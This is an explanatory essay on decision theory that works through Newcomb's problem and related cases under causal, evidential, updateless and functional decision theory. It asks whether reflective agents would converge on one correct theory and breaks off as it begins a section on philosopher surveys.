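# Whether sufficiently reflective agents would converge on one correct decision theory

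## Newcomb's problem and the theories that disagree about it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Most decision theorists agree on the broad rule that an agent should maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies how good each possible outcome is by how probable it is, and adds up the results. It then takes the option with the largest total.

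The theories disagree about which probabilities to use when calculating expected utility. The disagreement makes no difference to most choices, but it matters when a choice correlates with something it does not cause. Some people expect that all capable agents who reflected on such cases for long enough would arrive at the same theory. Others expect the result to depend on the procedures, values and priors each agent started with (priors are the probabilities an agent assigns before taking its evidence into account). Both camps argue from the same few cases, most of which derive from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

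The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example that shows why the probabilities need care. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying makes it more likely. He needs the probability of passing if he studies and the probability of passing if he doesn't. The theories agree on this, but they disagree about what "if" means in that sentence.

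### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with a good record has already guessed which she would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She knows all of this, and knows that nothing she does now can change what the box contains.

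| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells her to choose the act that, conditional on her doing it, gives the highest expected value. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Then the fact that she takes one box is strong evidence that the million is there, and the sums are:

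One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So an EDT agent takes one box, and the expected values of the two options are far apart. The predictor doesn't need to be especially accurate for EDT to favour one box. If p is its accuracy, the two options have equal expected value when p × 1,000,000 = (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000, which gives p = 0.5005. EDT therefore favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is barely better than a coin flip. The threshold is so low because the prize in the opaque box is a thousand times the prize in the other.

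Causal decision theory (CDT) tells her to choose the act whose expected causal consequences are best. Her choice has no effect on the contents of the opaque box, so a CDT agent gives the box some probability q of being full and uses the same q for both options:

One box: q × $1,000,000

Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Whatever q is, the second total is $1,000 larger. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the box is full, she compares $10,000 with $11,000. If she thinks the chance is 99%, she compares $990,000 with $991,000. She can also see this from the table without calculating, because the lower row beats the upper row in each column. Decision theorists call this dominance. The student used the same argument, and causal theorists hold that it failed there because studying changes the chance of passing, but works here because taking a box does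 not change the chance that it is full.

Agents who reason this way mostly get only $1,000, because a good predictor foresees their reasoning. Causal theorists accept this, but usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a two-boxer who finds an empty box would have got nothing by taking only that box. One-boxers find it hard to accept a standard of rational choice whose followers predictably end up with less money, and philosophers remain divided between the two positions.

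### Where the formulas part

Written out, the two theories look nearly identical:

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A & S)

A is an act, S ranges over the possible states of the world, and u(A & S) is how good it is to do A when S holds. The first formula is essentially the one Richard Jeffrey used in 1965, in the form Brad Armendt sets out. The second goes back to a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

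The two formulas use the same values u but different probabilities. P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability of S given that she in fact does A. P(A > S) is the probability that S would hold if she were to do A. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% predictor, the conditional probability of a full box is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. The causal probability of a full box is q in both cases, because her choice doesn't affect what is in the box.

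*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) illustrates how the evidential and causal readings can differ. An agent may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If she in fact takes the $1, she probably has a good reason; perhaps a man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she were to take the $1 instead of the $100, as things stand, she would be poorer. The example makes the causal reading look like common sense. It also shows that EDT needs the agent's beliefs about her own future acts. P(S | A) is P(S & A) divided by P(A), so when she is certain that she will not do A, P(S | A) is undefined and EDT cannot score the act.

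CDT has other formulations. Lewis summed over hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's act. The computer scientist Judea Pearl drew causal diagrams and defined an operation, written do(A), that sets the act directly and lets only its effects change. These versions can differ in odd cases, but all recommend taking both boxes.

### A twin and a cigarette

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the psychological twin version, the players reason in the same way and know it. Yudkowsky and Soares set the payoffs for this version at $1,000,000 each for mutual cooperation and $1,000 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

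These are the payoffs in the Newcomb table, with "the twin cooperates" in place of "the predictor expected one-boxing". Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems share a structure. A CDT agent defects because her choice cannot affect her twin's. An EDT agent cooperates because her choice to cooperate is strong evidence that her twin will too. The case matters because it requires no predictor, only two agents who think alike. Two copies of one program with the same input would think exactly alike.

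The smoking lesion problem supports the opposite conclusion. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at the equivalent of $1,000 and not dying of cancer at the equivalent of $1,000,000. The question is whether she should smoke.

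Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers have the lesion. Conditional on smoking, her chance of escaping cancer is then 10.8%, so under EDT, smoking is worth $108,000 plus $1,000, or $109,000. Conditional on abstaining, her chance is 89.2%, so abstaining is worth $892,000. EDT therefore seems to recommend abstaining. Many people find this plainly wrong, because she either has the lesion already or doesn't, and abstaining will not remove it. Lewis complained that such an agent is managing the news. A CDT agent uses the same probability of cancer for both acts, finds smoking $1,000 better, and smokes.

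Defenders of EDT can reply that if the lesion works by making people want to smoke, an agent who notices that desire (a "tickle") already has evidence of the lesion. Among people who feel the desire, going on to smoke may be no further evidence, and in that case EDT recommends smoking as well. How often this defence succeeds depends on how much an agent knows about her own motives. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that it can also yield a version of EDT that two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, which people who favour EDT because one-boxing wins the million may not want.

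Gibbard and Harper held that a rational agent must treat Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem alike, and either two-box and smoke or one-box and abstain. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because the predictor responds to how the agent makes decisions and the lesion does not. They support this with a test from causal reasoning. If, before the predictor made its guess, a CDT agent were offered a binding contract to take one box, she would sign it, because signing would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing. She would change how she makes decisions for the same reason, if she could. But she would decline a binding contract not to smoke, because signing it would not change whether she has the lesion.

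### Acting on the plan you would have made

The contract suggests that an agent might evaluate whole plans instead of single acts. Two further cases support this idea, because CDT and EDT both fail in them.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named for the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and pay him. The driver cannot make her pay once they arrive, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she intends to. Being left behind is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

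Once she is safe in the city, paying causes nothing except the loss of $1,000, so under CDT she should keep the money. She should also keep it under EDT, because she already knows that she has reached the city and paying is no longer evidence of a better outcome. If she foresees this in the desert, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and 99 times in 100 the driver leaves her there. An agent who reliably pays has an expected loss of $10,990 (a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance that the driver mistakenly leaves her behind). An agent who reliably refuses has an expected loss of $990,000.

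In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only for agents who would leave the $1,000 behind if they saw the second box full. CDT and EDT agents would take both boxes even then, so they seldom see two full boxes. Many philosophers still think that taking both is right. Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that two-boxing is rational here because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost all one-boxers leave with a million. He disputes that the success of a type of agent shows that its act was rational.

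*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case in which the agent asked to pay has not even had her life saved. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, tells her that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over $100 if the coin landed tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100. Omega will never return, and nothing good will come of paying.

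Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. Once the agent has lost the toss, paying is worth −$100. *Updateless Decision Theory*, published on the web forum LessWrong, where much of this work first appeared, notes that CDT and EDT agents would both commit to paying beforehand but refuse afterward. The hitchhiker who pays has at least reached the city because she could be relied on to pay, whereas the agent who pays Omega would have gained only if the coin had landed the other way, and she knows it did not.

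Updateless decision theory (UDT) says to pay. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, set out the idea, and its core is a change in what the agent chooses and from where. It chooses a policy, which is a rule assigning an act to everything the agent might observe, and it follows the policy that looked best from its prior, before it learned what it now knows. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the procedure down. Before any input arrives, the algorithm computes for every policy f

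EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E is a way things could go, U(E) is how good that would be, and M(f, E) is the weight that E gets if the algorithm implements f. It picks the f with the highest total. When an observation comes, it looks up what f prescribes and does that, with no fresh calculation.

In counterfactual mugging, an agent who follows UDT pays. The agent can still respond to new information, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, but it always ranks policies by its prior probabilities. If its prior had given heads a probability below about 1%, the best policy would have been to refuse. Two agents who both follow UDT can therefore face the same Omega and act differently, one paying and the other refusing, because their priors differ.

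The definition also leaves open whether the weight M should reflect everything that correlates with the policy, including lesions, or only what in some sense depends on it. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, takes the second view. An FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Their analogy is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but both will show 7336 because they compute the same function. A good predictor resembles the second calculator because it has a working model of the agent, whereas the lesion computes nothing about her.

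FDT's formula applies Pearl's operation to the output of a decision function instead of to an act. A CDT agent with observations x maximises expected value given do(act = a) and x, whereas an FDT agent maximises it given do(FDT(P, G, x) = a), where P is her probabilities and G is a diagram of what depends on what, including logical dependence. She asks what would follow if this very procedure, with these inputs, returned a. For Newcomb's problem at 99% accuracy, that gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, the same figures as EDT's. For the lesion problem it gives CDT's answer, because her chance of cancer does not change when she varies the output. Because x enters only as an input to the function, the agent does not take it as given that she has reached the city, so she pays the driver. By the same formula, she also pays Omega.

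FDT and UDT therefore overlap a great deal, especially since Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT also chooses among policies. UDT contributes the idea of judging policies from the standpoint of the prior, and FDT contributes an account of what varies with the choice. That account is incomplete, as its proposers acknowledge. If the function in fact returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336, and nobody has a settled theory of what would follow from that. FDT's formula needs the diagram G as an input, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to construct such a diagram is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

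| Case | CDT | EDT | UDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain, unless the tickle defence works | Depends on how M treats the correlation | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box | One box |
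| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |

Most everyday choices would have the same entry in every column of this table. CDT, EDT and FDT must agree whenever the agent's act causes everything that correlates with it, and UDT must agree with them if, in addition, nobody's behaviour depends on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. The student's case roughly meets both conditions. Studying correlates with passing because it helps him pass, so all four theories recommend studying. Exceptions occur outside thought experiments, for instance when two people who think alike face a prisoner's dilemma, but an agent could go a long time without meeting one that showed which theory it followed.

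## What convergence would mean, and whether there is one correct theory

Two agents can share a decision theory in at least three senses. They can reach the same verdicts, such as taking one box in Newcomb's problem. They can use the same decision procedure, which is the method an agent follows to make a choice. Or they can accept the same criterion of rightness, which is a standard for which acts are rational, whether or not anyone uses it to decide. Reflective agents could come to share one of these without the others, so anyone who predicts convergence needs to specify what the agents will converge on.

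### Verdicts, procedures and criteria

Agents who reach the same verdicts in some problems may still follow different decision theories. EDT and FDT agents both take one box in Newcomb's problem and both cooperate with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, but they disagree about whether to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker.

The gap between procedures and criteria is less obvious, but ethics has a familiar example. A utilitarian may believe that the right act is whichever one produces the most happiness, but decide what to do by following rules such as keeping promises and telling the truth, because she has noticed that people who calculate case by case do it badly. She chose this procedure because of her criterion, even though the two differ.

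A believer in CDT can be in the same position. Suppose an engineer accepts CDT as her criterion of rightness and has to build a machine that will face Newcomb's problem, where the predictor will inspect the finished machine. By her own standard she should build a one-boxer, for the same reason a CDT agent would sign a binding contract to take one box. She will also think the machine acts irrationally when it leaves the $1,000 behind.

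In the LessWrong essay *Realism and Rationality*, Ben Garfinkel thinks that causal decision theorists would not recommend building an AI system that only ever acts rationally by CDT's standard, if the system will live among Newcomb problems and cannot modify itself. He also describes a case in which no course of action satisfies the CDT criterion from beginning to end. An agent is going to meet a perfect predictor, and can first have brain surgery that commits her to taking one box. Having the surgery is rational by CDT's standard, but taking one box afterwards is not. If she skips the surgery and takes both boxes, her choice of boxes is rational, but she was irrational to skip the surgery.

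The engineer's answer also depends on timing. If the predictor made its guess before she began work, by studying her and not the machine, nothing she builds can change what is in the opaque box, and by the CDT criterion she should build a two-boxer. Two people with the same criterion can therefore favour different procedures because they are in different circumstances. (What a CDT agent does when it can rewrite itself is a longer story, and a later section tells it.)

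People with different criteria can also favour the same procedure. An engineer who believes in UDT would build the same one-boxing machine to face the predictor that inspects it. The two engineers would disagree only about whether the machine acts rationally when it takes one box, and examining the machines could not reveal that disagreement.

Garfinkel also infers from this that it makes sense to ask how well an algorithm performs, once somebody has specified how to measure performance, but not how well a claim about which acts are rational performs. He thinks that advocates of FDT often switch between discussing algorithms and making claims about rational acts, and that this partly explains why academic decision theorists have found their arguments hard to follow.

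### Correctness and convergence are separate questions

The convergence claim concerns agents who have gone through idealised reflection, which means they have examined their own beliefs, values and procedures with ample time, information and skill, and revised them accordingly. The claim would be true by definition if an agent counted as sufficiently reflective only once she had found the correct theory. For the claim to be substantive, we must define reflection without reference to the theory agents end up with, for instance as a thousand years of thought with access to every argument and no logical errors.

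A claim of convergence has to say which agents it covers. "Every possible agent would converge" is much stronger than "most agents people are likely to build would converge", and one agent that never converges would refute only the stronger claim.

With those details fixed, reflective agents could converge or fail to converge whether or not there is one correct theory.

1. There is one correct theory, and reflective agents converge on it. The student who argued that studying was pointless made a mistake, and anyone who thinks carefully enough about his argument finds it. If Newcomb's problem is like that, either the one-boxers or the two-boxers are making a mistake that longer thought would expose.

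2. There is one correct theory, and some reflective agents never find it. Suppose that CDT is the correct criterion, and that an agent has spent her life among accurate predictors, collecting a million dollars each time she takes one box. She can state the causal argument perfectly and is not convinced by it. Nothing that happens to her will ever show her that she is wrong.

3. There is no correct theory, and reflective agents converge anyway. Suppose that every agent wants money and that they all live among predictors who inspect agents before filling the boxes. Whatever theory an agent starts with, she has a reason to turn herself into a one-boxer. The agents end up with the same procedure because they have similar wants and similar surroundings.

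4. There is no correct theory, and reflective agents don't converge. One agent cares most about never knowingly taking the worse of two options. Another cares most about having a standard that would not advise her to abandon it. In some problems nobody can have both, so each agent keeps the principle she cares about more.

The third combination matters most for the argument from convergence to correctness. If agents with very different histories all arrived at one theory, shared wants and surroundings could explain their agreement as well as the discovery of a fact could. Before inferring that the theory was correct, one would have to rule out that explanation, for example by checking that agents who had never met a predictor arrived at the same theory. The second combination means that lasting disagreement would not show that there is no correct theory.

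### The case for realism

Normative realism is the view that there are facts about what an agent should do or believe. Anti-realists deny this in two main ways. Error theorists hold that all claims about what people should do are false. Non-cognitivists hold that sentences about what people should do are not claims, and that somebody who says "you should maximise expected utility" is expressing approval of maximising it.

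Garfinkel noticed that many people on LessWrong call themselves anti-realists and also argue that CDT and EDT are incorrect and that some newer theory, such as FDT, is correct. This reminds him of an atheist who eagerly follows debates about which god is the true one. His argument has two premises:

- To call a decision theory correct is to make a claim about what agents should do.
- If anti-realism is true, no claim about what agents should do is true.

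So if anti-realism is true, no decision theory is correct. This does not show that realism is true, and Garfinkel does not claim that it is. He finds realism suspicious because it is unclear what sort of property "should-ness" is and how anyone would detect it. But he argues that people who reject realism need to explain what they are arguing about.

Garfinkel answers the obvious objection to the first premise, that "correct" just means "performs best", by arguing that which algorithm performs best depends on which alternatives one compares. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, for example, two agents run the same algorithm. If only one of them had been born with a different algorithm, she would earn $1,000 more if it defected, whatever the other agent did. If both had been born with the different algorithm, both would do far better if it cooperated. Both comparisons are clear, but they favour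 opposite algorithms. Saying which comparison matters seems to require a claim about what agents should care about when they choose, which brings back the first premise.

Someone who rejects the second premise could say that facts about what agents should do are ordinary facts about the natural world. For example, "she should do it" might mean that doing it maximises the expected fulfilment of her desires. On this view, which philosophers call naturalist realism, a decision theory could be correct without any mysterious, non-natural property.

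Garfinkel uses an argument from Derek Parfit to reject the view that "should" means "maximises expected desire fulfilment". A dying man who cares only about pleasure and pain can accept a year of certain torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The expected pain and pleasure cancel, and the lollipop makes the total very slightly positive. One theorist says he should accept because the expected value is positive, and another says he should refuse because he is almost certain to suffer for nothing. If the definition were right, the first theorist would be stating a tautology and the second would be contradicting herself, yet they seem to have a real disagreement.

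The same argument works for Newcomb's problem. If "rational" means "has the best expected causal consequences", CDT is true by definition and EDT is a misuse of language. Defining it in terms of conditional expectation gives the opposite result. So the argument shows that a definition can't settle the dispute. But it gives a reason to believe in further facts about rationality only if the two sides disagree about more than how to use the word, which anti-realists doubt.

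Garfinkel also cites another of Parfit's arguments, that if there are no facts about what anyone should believe, then it is not a fact that anyone should believe anti-realism. Parfit conceded that this may not refute anti-realism, since a view can be true even if nobody has a reason to believe it.

On the other side, Garfinkel thinks the philosopher Sharon Street has an argument against realism that nobody has answered. Natural selection shaped human intuitions about what to do, but it did not select them for matching any normative facts, so if they do match, that is an unexplained coincidence. A realist can reply that the facts exist but people cannot perceive them, though Garfinkel expects most people would find this absurd. This possibility still matters for convergence because it is an extreme version of the second combination, in which there is a correct theory but reflection doesn't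 help anyone find it.

### How anti-realists reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith would take one box in Newcomb's problem, and he doesn't much mind whether anyone calls that rational. Two-boxing is rational on the causal reading of "if", and one-boxing is rational on the evidential reading. When Carlsmith imagines facing the boxes, he asks what to do, and he sees no need to ask which reading gives the true sense of "rational".

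This answers Garfinkel by giving up the word "correct", but Carlsmith admits that it has a drawback. He argues elsewhere that CDT is wrong and that defecting against a perfect copy of oneself would be crazy, and there is something slippery about saying so and then, under pressure, retreating to the position that everyone has their own way of choosing. He considers rewording the claims as "I reject CDT", but suspects that this would lose something. If the rewording is right, the convergence question becomes the psychological question of whether other agents would also reject CDT after enough thought.

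*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, another LessWrong essay, takes on the idea that the better theory is simply the one that leads to better outcomes. A comparison of outcomes is always a comparison with something that didn't happen, and the essay lists eight ways to specify what that is. Three of them are enough to see the problem:

- Suppose that a miracle overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice. Which act then leaves her richer? Taking both boxes, because the predictor did not foresee the miracle.
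- Which actual agents end up richer, those who tend to take one box or those who tend to take both? Those who take one.
- Which programmers produce richer agents? That depends on what the predictors in the agents' world examine, and on whether they punish agents for having programmers with a particular theory.

The essay concludes that once someone has specified precisely what she wants from a decision theory, nothing is left to argue about, because the specification determines the answer. It compares the dispute over decision theories to arguments about the best programming language, and contrasts it with a dispute about the chemical structure of benzene, where there is a fact to find.

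"Better outcomes" does seem to have several meanings, with different theories winning under different ones. The conclusion that there is "nothing left to argue about" is less well supported. A causal theorist would say that an agent standing in front of the boxes faces the question about the miracle, because she is choosing an act and can no longer choose what kind of agent to be. A one-boxer would say that no miracle is going to happen, and that she has no reason to care how an agent with suspended programming would do. Both give reasons for using one comparison over another. Perhaps those reasons ultimately rest on taste, but the list of eight questions doesn't show that, and the essay claims only to have made a strong case on first inspection.

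The essay also gives the example of an agent who falls from the Empire State Building. Floating Decision Theory recommends that she float gently to the ground when she passes the fifth floor. Floating would be the best outcome, but recommending it doesn't count in the theory's favor, because she can't float. The essay argues that Newcomb's problem has the same defect, since an accurate predictor makes it physically impossible for the agent to do anything except what she does. But the essay grants that every choice is like that if physics is deterministic, and people still find it useful to ask what to choose. A reader added that a theory of choice is about how to handle the options one has, and that someone who suddenly remembers she is wearing flying boots should float.

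Another reader thought a better comparison was chemistry before the discovery of the elements. Cooks, metalworkers and alchemists each had their own way of classifying materials, and they might reasonably have concluded that no classification was best, but modern chemistry turned out to be far better than any of them. On this view, UDT and other recent work are signs that decision theory is undergoing a similar change. A third reader replied that the comparison suits people who want to build useful agents, as chemists want to make useful materials, but that most of the debate is about what is rational, regardless of what anyone wants to build. In the terms used above, progress like that in chemistry would be a reason to expect convergence on procedures, but not on the criterion of rightness.

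A commenter on Garfinkel's essay gives a different anti-realist argument, pointing out that people sometimes want a combination of properties that nothing can have. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this about voting systems, and people responded by giving up the search for a perfect one, though they still think some systems are better than others. Similarly, it may be that no decision theory can have all the properties people want from a "rational" one, even if some theories are better than others.

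Decision theory has at least one such conflict. People would like a criterion of rightness that never counts making things definitely worse as rational, and that never recommends becoming an agent who ignores it. These requirements conflict in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. A criterion that never requires anyone to make things definitely worse allows an agent to take both boxes when she sees that both are full. But before the prediction, she would do better to become an agent who leaves the $1,000 behind, and a criterion based on consequences will recommend that she do so. UDT avoids this conflict, but it requires its followers to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging.

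A realist can accept all of this, drop one of the two requirements, and still believe that there is a correct criterion of rightness. Similarly, someone who notices that they believe a politician is both incompetent and brilliantly carrying out a secret plan will give up one of those beliefs but still believe that the politician exists. The trouble with this reply is that people have other evidence that the politician exists, while it is less clear what evidence anyone has for a correct criterion of rightness apart from the properties they hoped it would have.

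### Momentum and fitness

The phrase "realism about rationality" often comes up in these discussions but means something else. Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, introduced it in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate that followed. It refers to "a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists can define momentum in one short equation and prove things about it, but biologists can't do the same for evolutionary fitness, because fitness depends on nearly everything about an animal's body and surroundings. Ngo listed the existence of an ideal decision theory among the ideas that seem natural to someone with this mindset.

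Ngo was sceptical. Human intelligence is messy, and so are neural networks, the closest thing to it that anyone has built. He thought that even a much more intelligent agent might be made of loosely connected parts, and that it might only roughly have beliefs and goals. When a friend said that having contradictory moral preferences was as intolerable as believing 51 to be prime, Ngo answered that preferences were more like tastes in food.

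If Ngo was right, reflective agents might not even converge on a procedure. An agent made of such parts could be extremely capable but have only a collection of habits that work, with no general method of choice for reflection to improve. But Ngo offered this as a default assumption, and said the essay was meant to explain his view more than to defend it. He also noted that messy human intelligence copes with many tasks it did not evolve for, which is some evidence against his view. He has since changed his mind and now endorses something close to the view he was criticising.

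According to the wiki page, people disagree even about what the disagreement is. Part of the confusion is that Ngo's question and Garfinkel's are independent. There could be a simple mathematical theory of how capable agents choose without any fact about how anyone should choose, or a correct criterion of rightness that no capable agent comes close to satisfying.

### Uniqueness and permissivism

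There might be several correct decision theories, rather than one or none. Epistemologists, who study what people should believe, have debated a parallel possibility. Roger White defended uniqueness, the view that a given body of evidence allows only one rational attitude to any claim. On this view, two jurors who have heard the same testimony cannot both be rational if one thinks the defendant guilty and the other thinks him innocent. Permissivists believe that both jurors can sometimes be rational.

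White asked why a permissivist juror would bother to weigh the evidence. If the evidence allows either belief, she could take a pill that gave her one at random. Miriam Schoenfield answered that a juror has her own standards for weighing evidence and expects them to lead her to the truth. The pill might give her the belief that her standards count against, so she has a reason to refuse it, and she can still grant that a juror with other standards is rational. Matthew Kopec and Michael Titelbaum pointed out that uniqueness can be a claim about what a body of evidence supports or about what people who have that evidence may believe.

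In decision theory, uniqueness is the view that exactly one theory is correct for every agent, and permissivism is the view that more than one can be fully rational. White's question applies here too. If one-boxing and two-boxing are both rational, why not choose by tossing a coin? Schoenfield's answer also applies, because an EDT agent expects far more money from one-boxing, so by her own standards it would be foolish to let a coin decide.

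Unlike believers in CDT and EDT, the jurors want the same thing, a true belief, and a confession could show which of them had it. Garfinkel notes that believers in the two theories already agree about how much money each kind of agent tends to win. No later discovery about the boxes would show that either set of standards had failed at something both sides were trying to do. This helps the permissivist, because neither side can point to a record of errors by the other. But it also means that an agent's confidence in her own standards has no independent support.

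Two philosophers have defended views they call pluralism about rational choice, though neither view is quite permissivism. *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (Spencer 2019) defines monism as the view that rational acts always maximise the same quantity. Causal theorists take this quantity to be U, the causal expected value, and evidential theorists take it to be V, the evidential expected value. Spencer thinks that different quantities matter on different occasions.

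His reason is that some cases seem to refute each monist theory. He is convinced that an agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes, so he rejects V. Against U he uses the Frustrater problem, in which an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in the boxes, trying to frustrate her. If it expected her to take one box, it put all the money in the other. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box.

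The U-values of the two boxes add up to $100 whatever she believes about the prediction, so at least one box is worth $50 or more, and a CDT agent never takes the $40 envelope. But if she settles on either box, she has strong evidence that it is empty, and the other starts to look better. In *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, Gallow calls CDT's permissions in such cases fickle, because CDT stops permitting an act as soon as the agent becomes confident that she will do it. Most people feel that she should take the envelope.

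Spencer proposes that an agent use U whenever some option has the highest U-value and still has it when she supposes that she will choose it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem passes this test. No option passes it in the Frustrater, so the agent should ignore the most recent stretch of history, including what is now in the boxes, and calculate again. Once she ignores the prediction and everything after it, each box is worth close to nothing to her, while the envelope is worth $40 and is still worth $40 when she supposes that she will choose it. If she had to ignore all of history, she would be maximising V.

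An evidential theorist can reject the first of the three premises in the argument for this rule. Spencer scores each quantity by how much value an agent should expect from maximising it, but he calculates that expectation as a causal theorist would, using the agent's present probabilities without conditioning on her act. This guarantees that no quantity that depends only on the agent's beliefs and desires can score higher than U. Spencer replies that he has found no plausible scoring method that favours V without sometimes ranking V above actual value (what an agent would get if she knew all the facts). He leaves EDT's defenders the challenge of finding one.

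The second premise is that a quantity can guide an agent to an option only if, once she supposes that she will choose the option, she can still see that it maximises the quantity. A committed CDT agent may deny this and accept an unstable answer. The third premise is that the more history a quantity ignores, the worse it scores. Spencer's evidence is a computer simulation of 15,000 random problems with four options each, in which U scored 1, three intermediate quantities scored 0.978, 0.969 and 0.965, and V scored 0.964. The scoring guaranteed that U would come first, so only the order of the others is a real result, though the gaps are small and the problems were random.

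Even if every premise holds, Spencer's view is compatible with there being one correct decision theory. He believes there is always a determinate fact about which options are rational, and his rule for finding it is the same for everyone, so reflective agents could converge on that rule.

In *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, Adam Bales argues that "rationally permissible" is indeterminate, as "tall" is. Somebody can make "tall" precise by drawing the line at 180 cm or at 185 cm, and neither line is the real one. Bales holds that CDT and EDT are each one way of making "permissible" precise. They agree on most choices, and there it is determinate what is permissible. They disagree in Newcomb's problem, so it is indeterminate whether one-boxing is permissible, and likewise for two-boxing. This differs from permissivism, which holds that both choices are rational.

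In a separate paper, Bales (2018) considers how an agent should act on such a judgement. He argues that there is a counterexample to a principle he finds compelling, roughly that she may choose any option that at least one precise version of the notion permits, since a critic could object only by taking sides between the versions. An agent who reached his view by reflection would therefore know that the notion was indeterminate and still have to work out how to choose.

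### What would count for or against convergence

For an anti-realist, the question is what agents do after reflection, so their behavior is direct evidence. The evidence would support convergence if agents that began with CDT, EDT and other theories, and with different priors, ended up with the same procedure and kept agreeing on problems new to all of them. Lasting disagreement among agents who could state each other's arguments and find no error in them would count against it. If agents grouped by circumstance, with one-boxers wherever predictors are common and two-boxers elsewhere, agreement within a group would show only that its members had adapted to the same conditions.

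A realist can test whether agents converge on the correct criterion by describing a single Newcomb problem that they had no chance to prepare for and asking which act is rational. Asking which machine they would build is a poor guide, because believers in CDT and UDT can build the same one. If CDT is correct and reflection works, reflective agents should build one-boxers and still say that the rational act is to take both boxes. Permanent disagreement about which act is rational would be evidence against the agents' ability to find the correct criterion, but it would not show that there isn't one.

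Spencer's rule recommends an unusual pair of choices, taking the envelope in the Frustrater and both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In the Frustrater, a CDT agent takes one of the boxes and an EDT agent takes the envelope. If agents from both camps came to make both of the choices Spencer recommends, they would be converging on something like his view. They would not be converging on it if CDT agents still took a box in the Frustrater after long thought.

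Differences among reflective agents would support permissivism only if the agents also judged one another rational. A one-boxer who fully understood a two-boxer would have to see no mistake in her choice and still go on one-boxing. If each thought the other mistaken, they would be disagreeing about which theory is correct. And if they all agreed with Bales, they might split evenly between one-boxing and two-boxing while accepting the same account of rational choice.

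## Surveys and experiments on what people choose

The closest available substitute for idealised reflection is the thinking people have done about Newcomb's problem. Some survey respondents are meeting the problem for the first time, while others have studied it for decades. If careful thought tends to lead people to the same answer, specialists should agree with one another more than beginners do, and their agreement should increase over the years.

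### Professional philosophers

In November 2009, the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers ran the first PhilPapers survey. They put 30 questions to philosophers at 99 departments, most of them highly ranked, in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, and 931 took part. For a second survey, in October and November 2020, the organisers wrote to 7,685 philosophers who taught in English-speaking countries or published in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Respondents could accept an answer, lean towards it, or say something else.

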